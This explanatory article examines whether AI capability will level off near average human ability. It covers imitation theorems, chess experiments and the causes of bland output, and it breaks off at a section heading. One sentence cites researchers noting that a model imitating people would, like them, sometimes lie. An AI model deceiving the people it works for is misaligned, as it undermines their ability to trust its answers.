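# Will General AI Plateau Near Average Human Ability, and What Would That Mean for Institutions?

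## What average human ability means and how the ceiling claim arose

General-purpose AI systems handle many kinds of intellectual work, from answering questions to writing software. The core of most of them is a large language model, a program that learned to generate text mainly from text people wrote. Some commentators therefore argue that these systems must level off near the ability of an ordinary person. Others expect AI to pass the best human experts by a wide margin, as it already has on some tasks. The two sides disagree about a capability ceiling, a level of ability that more training, data or computing power does not raise. If a ceiling exists near the human average, firms, universities and courts face a different future from the one most AI developers describe.

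A good part of the dispute comes from loose use of the word "average".

### Levels of human ability

Consider one task, drafting the contract for the sale of a small bakery, and four people who might attempt it.

| Level | Who this is | What the draft looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | The person in the middle when all adults stand in order of skill at the task | One page in plain words, with the names and the price, and nothing about who pays the bakery's existing debts |
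| Trained worker | Someone who does the task for a living to an ordinary standard, such as a junior solicitor | A usable contract adapted from a template, weak wherever this sale differs from the usual one |
| Expert | A skilled professional with long practice in the field | A contract that deals with the particular risks, such as a lease that the landlord may cancel when the owner changes |
| Best person alive | The single strongest practitioner | A way of structuring the sale that other experts had not thought of and later copy |

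Average human ability is what the median adult can do on a given task. Expert level is the performance of skilled professionals as a group, which is well short of the best person's. The human range runs from a weak performer to the best one. In contract drafting, the range is wide and the median adult is near the bottom, while in following a conversation the median adult is not far from the top. A machine at the human average could therefore be useless to a law firm but very useful at a reception desk.

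The median also differs from the mean. If 99 adults score 10 on a drafting test and one lawyer scores 90, the median is 10 and the mean is 10.8. For rare skills the median can be close to zero, since most people have never tried the task, so a fairer standard might be the median adult after some training. Writers on AI often switch between the trained and untrained standards.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with the breadth of a human mind, differ on the level of human ability required. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues) sets the bar at a "well-educated adult", which is above the median in most of the world, and tests for it in ten equally weighted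 areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. In *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, Miessler points to a similar gap in talk of AI as a co-worker. The median IQ is 100, but he estimates that a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs one nearer 120.

No AI system is equally capable at every task. Hendrycks and colleagues found "jagged" profiles in the models they tested, which were strong on knowledge but very poor at storing long-term memories. Genewein and colleagues conclude from this unevenness that the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will already be superhuman on many of them. Average-level AI, meaning a general AI whose ability per copy stops near average human ability, is therefore something of an idealisation, but it is still useful for working out what effects a ceiling would have.

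### Three different ceiling claims

People who discuss AI and average human ability may be making any of three claims, and they often use evidence for one to support another.

The bland-output claim is that the essays, jokes and scripts a model typically produces read like everyone else's. This can be true of a very able system. A first-rate lawyer may write boilerplate all day because clients want it, and those documents are weak evidence of what the lawyer could do with a hard case.

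The single-model claim is that one copy of a model, however well a user instructs it, cannot complete tasks much beyond the ability of an average person. Only tests of a model's best work on hard tasks provide direct evidence about this claim.

The all-systems claim extends the limit to everything engineers can build from models, including thousands of copies that divide the work and models equipped with search engines or proof-checking software. A company of ordinary employees can build an aircraft that none of them could design alone. Anyone who holds the claim must therefore also assume that organisation and tools add little when the members are machines.

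The all-systems claim implies the single-model claim, but not the reverse, and the bland-output claim implies neither. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will plateau near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". Because of that qualification, their view counts less against the single-model claim than against the all-systems claim. Their bar for superintelligence, meaning AI far above human level in nearly every domain, is also collective, since a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem.

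### How developers make a language model and how people use it

Arguments for and against a ceiling usually attach to one particular stage in the making of a model.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers assemble a very large body of mostly human writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the token that did come next more probable. The usual penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of reasoning. The text comes from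 both novices and experts, and the central question about imitation is whether a model trained on this mixture ends up with their average skill.

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Preference tuning turns it into an assistant. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Other AI models can also do the rating. This process trains the model to produce answers that raters approve of, and raters can approve only of qualities they notice.

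Reinforcement learning on results uses a different standard from RLHF. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. This works best on tasks where software can test the result, such as writing a formal proof or a program that must pass a set of tests. No human solution has to exist beforehand, because the software only has to test whether an answer is correct.

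The last step comes after training, each time someone uses the model. The model still gives only probabilities, so the software has to pick a token, and a setting called the sampling temperature decides how strongly the pick favours the likeliest candidates. With temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

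Suppose a model is continuing a contract after the words "The seller shall" and gives "transfer" a probability of 60 per cent, "deliver" 30 and "convey" 10. At a temperature of *T* = 1, these probabilities are unchanged. At *T* = 0.5, "transfer" rises to about 78 per cent and "convey" drops to 2. At *T* = 2, the probabilities flatten to roughly 47, 33 and 19. Raising the temperature makes the output more varied and less predictable, with more mistakes. The parameters, which hold what the model has learned, stay the same at every temperature.

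### From Minsky's forecast to the "median human"

People measured AI against the average person long before anyone proposed average ability as its limit. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that understood about 100 words of English and could find a ramp, push it against a platform and roll up it to knock a block off. Darrach also attributed to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, a forecast that within three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Colleagues Darrach consulted thought the timetable wishful, and many suggested 15 years instead.

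Minsky's forecast is famous for being wrong about the date, but fewer people know that he also expected machines to pass the human average quickly. He thought a machine at that level would start to educate itself, reach genius level within a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, revived the yardstick half a century later. International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* reports that he described AGI in a September 2023 magazine profile as equivalent to "a median human that you could hire as a coworker". He had said elsewhere that such a coworker could learn to be a doctor or a very competent programmer. This is a generous idea of the median, much closer to the ability of a trained worker.

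The reaction was hostile, as shown by the title of *Tech bros like OpenAI’s Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023), the Oxford Internet Institute's short notice of the press coverage. Brent Mittelstadt, the institute's director of research, called the comparison of AI with median or average humans "a bit offensive". One artist on social media saw eugenics and class prejudice in it. These critics objected to ranking people and to the prospect of replacing them, but did not address whether AI would stop at the median.

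Altman had not proposed that it would, either. In *AI for the Next Era*, a 2022 interview, he told the investor Hoffman that the biggest systematic mistake people were making was to expect AI only to repeat what people had already done, without adding to scientific knowledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, he believed that AI would take over average services first, while human experts continued to outperform machines in their own fields. Genewein and colleagues likewise use the median as the starting point for their 2026 report on what lies beyond it.

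The idea that AI stops at the average reached a wide audience from outside the field. In January 2026 the actor and film-maker Ben Affleck told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the writing of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini was bad because "by its nature, it goes to the mean, to the average". Hindustan Times' *Ben Affleck praised for surprisingly sharp take on AI* collected admiring responses, including one user's claim that AI cannot write a striking headline "because it's trained to produce averages". Affleck went from this claim about bland output to a forecast about ability. Fox News' *Ben Affleck downplays AI fears in film industry* reports that he thought AI was unlikely to write anything meaningful or make whole films, and expected it to become a tool, much like visual effects. He was not opposed to AI, and Fore (2026), in *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs*, notes that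 he sold his own AI start-up to Netflix for $587 million that year.

### The two positions

In his blog essay *The Impossible Backhand*, which starts from Affleck's remark, Dubach argues for a ceiling on several grounds. A language model produces likely continuations, and outstanding work is by definition unexpected. Human raters prefer what sounds familiar, so preference tuning pulls the model further toward the middle. AI-generated text is filling the internet, and later models that train on it lose the rare cases first. Specialist knowledge appears in few documents, so models learn it poorly. By one estimate he cites, halving an error rate takes over 500 times as much computing power, so adding more is a weak remedy. The essay's title comes from an AI-generated tennis video that looked real to Dubach until a colleague who had played competitively saw that nobody hits a backhand that way.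 Dubach puts the limit well above average, at perhaps the 95th or 98th percentile of looking perfect. The stronger version of the argument, which puts the ceiling near the median, adds that a machine's only source of skill is the people it copies, and that most people are not experts.

Those who expect no such ceiling reply that the training text also includes experts' work, and that predicting an expert's next line takes some of the expert's skill. Reinforcement learning on results then removes the need for a human example. Genewein and colleagues add that digital machines can take in several books within seconds, copy themselves without loss and share what each copy has learned. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They also list feats already beyond ordinary experts, such as an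 AI-constructed blow-up proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They concede that present methods may still reach limits by the end of the decade. But those limits would come from physics, the mathematics of computation or diminishing returns on research, none of which is obviously tied to the median adult's ability.

The price of AI at its current level will probably keep falling whether or not its abilities plateau. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs for a fixed task fall fourfold each year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This projection doesn't depend on the best models becoming more capable.

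## What a model learns by imitating many people

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many people, most of whom are not experts. The argument that AI will plateau near average human ability builds on this fact and on an old expectation in machine learning that an imitator will be no better than whoever it imitates. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) describes imitation methods as typically unable to outperform the demonstrator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise argues that there is no reason to believe pure imitation would make a model more capable than the people it imitates.

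The 2019 paper also reports an exception, a method that beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks on simulated robots and Atari video games. The method adds noise to a copied behaviour to produce worse and worse versions, infers from that ranking what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and trains a machine to achieve more of it. So even one demonstrator's behaviour can contain clues about how to do better. A model that copies many demonstrators has other ways to outperform them, and simple arithmetic shows when some of these work.

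### The averaging result

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the averaging argument into a theorem. Suppose that *k* people answer the same kinds of question. Given question *x*, person *i* gives answer *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). The training data contain a great many questions, each with an answer from one person picked at random. A model keeps its average penalty, −log *p*, as low as possible when its probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the data. A perfect imitator therefore learns the mixture of everyone's habits:

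*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

At a temperature of 1, the software draws answers with exactly these probabilities. That is the same as putting each question to a random member of the crowd. If *R* stands for the average score on a test, then

*R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ)

The imitator's score is the mean of the contributors' scores, so it cannot exceed the best contributor's score (Proposition 1 of the paper). This holds for any kind of model, even with unlimited data, so neither more text nor a larger network would raise this limit.

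Affleck's remark that AI "goes to the mean" is exactly right for such a machine, but the mean is that of its contributors. If every contributor were a senior solicitor, the machine would draft contracts as well as an average senior solicitor and far better than the median adult.

The theorem also requires that the software sample at a temperature of 1 and that every person be equally likely to have answered every question. Real chatbots often fail to meet these conditions.

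### How a low temperature works as a vote

As the temperature falls toward zero, the software comes closer to always picking the most likely answer. In a mixture, that is the answer with the most support across the contributors, so a low temperature amounts to holding a vote. By Proposition 2, sampling at any temperature below some threshold beats the best contributor if and only if always taking the top answer does. This is because the score approaches that of the top answer as the temperature approaches zero, so any lead the top answer has must appear before the temperature reaches zero.

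Whether the most common answer is better depends on how often people make the same mistakes. Suppose three chess players face the same position. If each finds the good move half the time and otherwise makes a blunder that neither of the others would make, the good move has 50 per cent of the mixture and each blunder about 17. Now suppose one player always finds the good move, while the other two make the same blunder 80 per cent of the time and otherwise find the good move. The good move then has (20 + 20 + 100)/3, or about 47 per cent, of the mixture, and the blunder is the most common answer at about 53 per cent.

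| Chance of playing the good move | Best single player | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone blunders differently | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Two players share a blunder | 100% | 47% | 43% | 0% |

A majority vote among three unreliable players produces perfect play if no two of them err on the same move, but when two make the same mistake, they outvote the one who was right.

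A model that picks the most common move can choose well even when the players it imitates are wrong most of the time. Suppose two players each pick the good move 40 per cent of the time, and each makes a different mistake the rest of the time. In an equal mix of their moves, the good move appears 40 per cent of the time and each mistake 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can outperform a single teacher who knows the right answer but sometimes slips at random, because the teacher still gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

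### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether real players tend to make different mistakes or the same ones. They trained several small language models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the chess website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500 depending on the model. The training data contained each game's moves and result as plain text, which the models processed one character at a time, but not the board, the rules or the ratings. To measure each model's strength, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and counted a loss whenever it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

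At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than anyone they had learned from. The model with the cap of 1500 did not surpass the players in its data. Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the 1000-cap model's chance of winning from 37.8 to about 40 per cent on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This pattern fits the voting explanation, because weak players often play sensibly until one big mistake decides the game.

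Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that 1000-rated players are like noisy versions of 1500-rated players, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves did become less varied as the cap rose. But these positions were mainly openings and endgames, and the comparison covers only three caps.

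Model size is another possible explanation. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model with the same number of parameters on games whose players had an average rating of about 1690. It won 64 per cent of its games against a Stockfish setting rated roughly 1300, which suggests that it played well below the level of the players it learned from. Models this small may lack the capacity to play much above 1500, whoever's games they train on.

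In *Transcendence*, a blog post on the experiment, Zhang and Malach (2024) give 1500 as roughly the rating of an average player. That average covers only people who play rated chess, who are much better at it than the median adult. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on weak players' games can reach an average player's level, but it doesn't show that a model trained on average players' games can reach an expert's.

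Maia, an earlier program that imitates human chess players, shows the same effect. It comes in versions for different skill levels, and each version plays above the level of its training games. Zhang and Malach note that the version trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently reaches about 1500. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, its makers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compare playing against it to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose odd mistakes average out.

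The Maia paper also reports a contrary finding. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. No program could do that if blunders were purely random. Shared errors are thus common even in chess, where every player learns quickly that a move was bad. In medicine or politics, feedback is slower and less clear, so there is less to stop a popular mistake from winning the vote.

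In Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that the chess result counts against treating the model as a step toward AGI. He sees the model as a tool for drawing out what a group already knows, and stresses that the models outdid only weak and middling players. Such players make many mistakes that most of their peers would recognise, so removing those mistakes improves play considerably, much as the average of many guesses about the weight of an ox beats most of the individual guesses. Highly skilled players make fewer such mistakes, which leaves less to remove. Zhang and colleagues similarly concede that they found no evidence that a low temperature produces solutions a human expert could not have devised.

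Farrell's interpretation fits this experiment well, but the experiment tested only voting. A model can also gain by giving more weight to some contributors than to others.

### One distribution for every context

Proposition 1 weights everyone equally on each question, but in real text lawyers write most of the contracts and cooks most of the recipes. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) lists "the average of the internet" as one of the misconceptions. Lin argues that a model learns a conditional distribution, meaning a separate set of probabilities for each context. After the first lines of a court judgment, the likely continuations are the ones judges write. Any averaging is over the people who might plausibly have written that text, and rare patterns remain in the distribution even if the software seldom selects them.

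Lin therefore regards bland output as mostly a result of product choices, such as low temperatures and cautious instructions. He suggests changing the prompt and the sampling settings to see whether the blandness remains. One of his examples is PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers. It reached a precision of 85.2 per cent on a test of questions about the research literature, against 73.8 per cent for experts with PhD-level training. Lin acknowledges that the improvement comes from the retrieval built around the model, so the result is evidence against the all-systems claim more than evidence about what imitation alone provides.

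Karvonen's chess model was not given the players' ratings, but it learned to estimate them from context, because a strong player's next move differs from a weak player's. A simple classifier given the model's internal activity could separate games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy. The same test on an untrained network gave 69.3 per cent.

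Karvonen then computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between strong and weak games, and added it to that activity while the model played. On boards scrambled with 20 random moves, this raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. He suggests that the random moves may have looked like the work of poor players, so the model carried on as a poor player would. On normal boards, adding the difference raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9 per cent.

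This matters for the single-model claim because a weak answer can reflect whom the model is imitating as much as what it can do, so a carelessly prompted test may underestimate the model. But the small gain on normal boards suggests that asking for an expert adds little when the model is already performing at its best.

### Four grades of superhuman performance

The economist Tom Cunningham noticed how little anyone had written about whether imitating humans limits an AI to human ability, and built his own model. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways an imitator can outperform the humans it learns from: noise, specialization, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. Cunningham distinguishes four standards for "superhuman", and how much each one of these ways helps depends on the standard.

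To illustrate the grades, suppose Ann and Ben each estimate two quantities whose true values are both 100. Ann guesses 100 and then 120, while Ben guesses 120 and then 100. Squaring each error and averaging over the two questions gives the following targets.

| Grade | The model's error must be no larger than | Target in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of the individual people's errors | 200 |
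| Medium | The error of the people's average answer | 100 |
| Strong | The error of the best single person | 200 |
| Super-strong | The error of whoever is best on each question | 0 |

Here the average answer, 110 both times, beats both people. With one expert in a crowd of novices, the best person would beat the average answer, so either the medium or the strong grade can be the harder one to reach. Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns the strong grade, since it compares the model with the best contributor over a whole test. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach the first three grades by removing noise and combining specialists. The last grade is the most demanding, because the model has to match Ann on her best question and Ben on his.

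### Noise and specialization

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three of these routes under controlled conditions. Their terms are denoising, selection and generalization, which correspond roughly to Cunningham's noise, specialization and interpolation. They invented facts linking fictional people, countries and other things, so that no model could already have learned them. Simulated experts, who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, then wrote short paragraphs about this fictional world. The researchers trained small existing language models on the paragraphs and had them complete statements of fact.

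In the denoising test, 100 experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, but the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own, consistent with Proposition 1. The test's design guaranteed that the errors would scatter, but Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

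Specialization does not depend on scattered errors. Cunningham's examples are questions about water, which a model answers like a hydrologist, and questions about insects, which it answers like an entomologist. Abreu and colleagues express the idea by replacing the equal shares in the mixture with *g*(*i*|*x*), the share of the text on question *x* that comes from person *i*. For a model to beat two people *a* and *b* by sampling from their mixture, the following must hold on average over the test questions:

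E[(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)(*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)] > 0

Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two people's expected scores on a question, and *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ are their shares of the text about it. In other words, each person must tend to write more about the questions they answer better.

Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 per cent. If the lawyer writes 90 per cent of the legal text and the doctor 90 per cent of the medical text, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 gets 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 per cent, beating both without taking a majority vote of their answers. If the shares are reversed, so that each writes most of the text in the field they know less about, the model gets 36 per cent and does worse than either.

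The second half of the experiment supports this. The researchers divided their invented world into 5,000 topics and gave each expert knowledge of 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they kept to their own topics. It dropped as the experts wrote more about things they did not know.

Cunningham's own model leads him to the same condition, that imitation works as well as it does because people mostly write about what they know. He expects it to go wrong for conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, where the people who write the most may be the least accurate. For instance, a model asked about astrology tends to answer as an astrologer would. The opposite problem arises when experts write down only part of what they know. A model trained on that part will generally do worse than they do on the rest. This gives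 some support to Dubach's point about specialist knowledge that appears in few documents, but the ceiling it implies varies by field and has no special connection to the median adult.

### Questions that no contributor could answer

Selection can make a model as good as its best contributor on each question. To do better, the model has to produce answers that none of its contributors had. Cunningham uses a small algebraic example to prove that this is possible.

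Suppose a bakery sells 500 loaves on a typical day. Sunshine adds 200 and rain subtracts 200, while a weekend adds 100 and a weekday subtracts 100. Ann works only at weekends and has seen 800 loaves sold in the sun and 400 in the rain. Ben works only on sunny days and has seen 800 sold at weekends and 600 on weekdays. Neither has worked on a rainy weekday or has enough information to work out its sales. A model with both sets of records can work out from Ann's that rain lowers sales by 400 compared with sunshine, and from Ben's that a weekday lowers them by 200 compared with a weekend. Subtracting both from the 800 sold on a sunny weekend day gives 200, which is correct.

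The example assumes that the two effects add up. If rain hurt sales much more on weekdays, the model would be confidently wrong. The example also assumes that Ann and Ben record only what they saw. Suppose instead that Ann assumes weekdays are like weekends, Ben assumes rain makes no difference, and both write down guesses for every kind of day. For a rainy weekend, Ann correctly writes 400 and Ben writes 800. A model that averages them learns 600, so it is less accurate than Ann on the days she knows best.

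Cunningham had little evidence from actual language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered questions fairly well in Catalan, although Catalan made up about 0.02 per cent of its training text, so it could presumably answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. Cunningham admitted that he had no clear example of a question that a model could answer accurately but no human could.

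Abreu and colleagues tested this idea directly. Each of their questions linked two facts, such as a person's employer and the country where that employer is based. A different expert knew each fact, so no single expert could answer the whole question. A model with about a billion parameters got 34 per cent of these questions right, against about 20 per cent for simple shortcuts based on which facts appear together. The model recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty lay in joining them. More varied wording in the training text raised its score to 37 per cent.

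The score rose above 60 per cent when the model could write out the intermediate step. Writing "her employer is such-and-such a company" splits a question that nobody could answer into two that somebody could. Step-by-step reasoning thus helps a model combine knowledge it already has but cannot easily combine in a single step. Abreu and colleagues do not cover the case where a model discovers a skill that none of its sources had, and they note that a controlled world of invented facts can only approximate real text.

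### Predicting more than the author knew

Two of Cunningham's routes don't appear in the taxonomy. The first involves priors, the expectations a learner has before seeing any data. A person and a machine can draw different lessons from the same observations, and the machine's may be better. Cunningham points to work going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas produced better clinical judgements than experts did, at least when there were only a few pieces of information to weigh. He had only hypothetical examples for language models.

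The best-known hypothetical case concerns the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s without finding the laws behind them. The If Anyone Builds It web page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, describes a model that has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. The better it predicts the position of Mars, the lower its penalty. Training would therefore strengthen any part of the model that captured how planets move, which Brahe never understood.

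The example shows that "imitating people" covers two different tasks. Predicting text that records opinions requires only knowing what people think. Predicting text that records measurements, experimental results or the output of computer programs can, if done well, require knowledge of the world that the writer lacked. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a system that predicts people can produce work beyond anyone it has seen, because it might predict what a more capable person would write. It also argues that such a system still cannot produce what no conceivable human could. Brahe's journal shows how loose this limit is. Any astronomer could write down a position for Mars, but nobody in 1601 could have reliably predicted it with the accuracy that Kepler's laws later allowed.

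Training may not find such laws in practice. According to the same web page, models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can predict accurately using a collection of local rules that stop working in unfamiliar cases. The thought experiment shows that imitation need not stop at the human level, but it gives no estimate of how often imitation goes further.

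Even a model that had learned the law might not reveal it when asked. Cunningham compares two prompts. "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?" looks like a question to a person, so the model should answer with that person's theory. "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" looks like the start of a record, so the model should give its best prediction of the observation. Telling a model to be truthful does not fully solve this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who promise to tell the truth still make mistakes and lie, and a good imitator would do both.

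Cunningham's last route is tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot explain. Most readers can recognise a persuasive speech, though few can write one. A model that has learned to predict people's judgements could search through many speeches for the one they would rate highest. Cunningham cites a system whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, but he doubts that the comparison was fair, because the writers and raters may have had different instructions. This route goes beyond copying text because it depends on training against human ratings, as in preference tuning.

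Cunningham could not tell from the evidence available in 2023 how often models reached the super-strong grade, partly because many tests use human answers as the answer key. A model that correctly identifies something the human markers missed would lose a point, so such a test can appear to show a ceiling at the human level when there is none.

### Where imitating experts falls short

Bengio and colleagues would welcome a human-level limit on AI for safety reasons, but they conclude that training an AI only to imitate people might not impose one. A language model imitates almost all written sources rather than one person, so it can plan using broader knowledge than anyone has. They add that computers can search through possibilities much faster than people and, like Genewein and colleagues, that copies of a model can share what they find. They do not measure how large any of these advantages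 would be. The argument about breadth applies to a single model, while the other two concern what engineers build around it.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) observed that pure imitation seemed to be of limited use for modelling sufficiently strong chess players. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) found that a small amount of search could help. They trained a program called Allie on 91 million human games, labelled with the players' ratings so that a user could ask for play at a given strength. Without search, Allie played worse than opponents rated 2500, who are stronger than 99.6 per cent of players on Lichess. When the researchers let it look ahead, trying an average of 50 continuations per move and using more of them where a human would think longer, it played about as well as those opponents. It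 still learned which moves to consider and how to judge who was winning entirely from human games.

The plain imitator probably lacked calculation. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) added Stockfish's evaluation of each of the 16 moves that the latest version of Maia ranked most likely, then measured how much better the combination predicted what people played. The prediction error fell by less than 1 per cent for players rated between 2500 and 2800, and by about 22 per cent for those above 3000. The gains were especially large where Maia's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it, which suggests that the strongest players were checking their ideas by looking ahead. The top group had only 105 players, but predictions improved for 91 per cent of them, and Carlson found the same pattern in the board game Go.

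Even in that top group, Maia's 16 candidates included the player's move 99.7 per cent of the time. Maia had learned which moves were worth considering, but was much worse at identifying which of them would work. Models trained on written work could have the same gap, since a published proof or legal brief usually leaves out the attempts its author tried and rejected. In chess, at least, the gap appears among the top fraction of a per cent of players, far above the average.

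## Why model output drifts toward the typical

A model can learn from experts and still answer most requests the way many other writers would. Affleck complained about this tendency in AI writing, and several processes contribute to it. People who rate answers during preference tuning tend to prefer familiar ones. The software that picks each token usually favours probable tokens. Developers may also train new models on text that older models wrote.

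### Raters prefer what they recognise

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the raters whose choices guide preference tuning systematically favour familiar text. The paper calls this tendency typicality bias and links it to well-established findings in psychology. The bias may be slight in any one comparison, but the reward model, which predicts raters' choices, can still learn it.

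The mathematics of RLHF shows what a slight bias can do. Training raises the expected reward *r* but subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model's probabilities *p*(*y*|*x*). With the usual penalty, the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to *p*(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*/β). Suppose the reward is the answer's real quality *q* plus a bonus for familiarity, α log *p*(*y*|*x*). The tuned model's probabilities π are then

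π(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p*(*y*|*x*)^(1 + α/β) exp(*q*/β)

When answers are equally good, only the exponent matters, and an exponent above 1 acts like a temperature below 1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, except that training has built the change into the model's parameters.

Reward models can add a bias of their own. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of model answers, 25 for each item. Reward models matched the human judgements less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, tuning will teach the assistant to neglect the other.

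Raters have some reason to distrust unusual text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which higher temperatures made writing much less coherent and only slightly more novel. It also reports an experiment in which post-training (all training after pretraining) made a model's writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when judging. A model may therefore be able to recognise good unusual work that it seldom writes.

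### Sampling leaves out rare choices

Many systems run at temperatures below 1, and some also exclude unlikely tokens altogether. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (Xie and Xie, 2025) describes two common cut-offs. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the contract example, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps "transfer" and "deliver", which together have 90 per cent of the probability, and removes "convey".

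Losing one unusual word hardly matters, but the losses add up over a document. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of choosing an unusual word at each of 20 places in a draft. About 88 per cent of drafts would then contain at least one unusual word, but none would if a cut-off excluded those words.

In one of two tests of the loss of variety, Xie and Xie asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in a long-running American survey. When the model had only each person's age, race and gender, its predictions varied much less than the real incomes. Adding occupation, and then five earlier incomes, brought the spread closer to that of the real incomes.

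This result would also hold for an ideal forecaster. If half the people in a group earn $20,000 and half earn $60,000, the guess with the smallest average squared error is $40,000 for everyone. The guesses then don't vary at all, although incomes do. In general, for an outcome *Y* and context *c*,

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y*|*c*]) + E[Var(*Y*|*c*)]

A forecaster who always predicts the expected value for each group reproduces only the differences between groups. More detail about each person lets the forecaster sort people into smaller groups, so some differences within the original groups become differences between the new ones, and the predictions spread out.

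The second test used 2,000 scientific abstracts. ChatGPT wrote new versions from the subject alone, from the title, from a summary or from the full abstract. Only the versions based on the full abstract came close to the variety of the originals. The test didn't compare ChatGPT with people who had equally little information, so it can't show how much of the sameness is specific to machines.

A model with a finite number of parameters will miss some real patterns, but that doesn't force it to give everyone the middle answer. A normal distribution has only two parameters, and sampling from it can reproduce the full spread of any quantity that follows it. This weakens Xie and Xie's argument that some loss of variance is inevitable because a model's parameters are finite and human life has endless variety.

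### How alike the answers are

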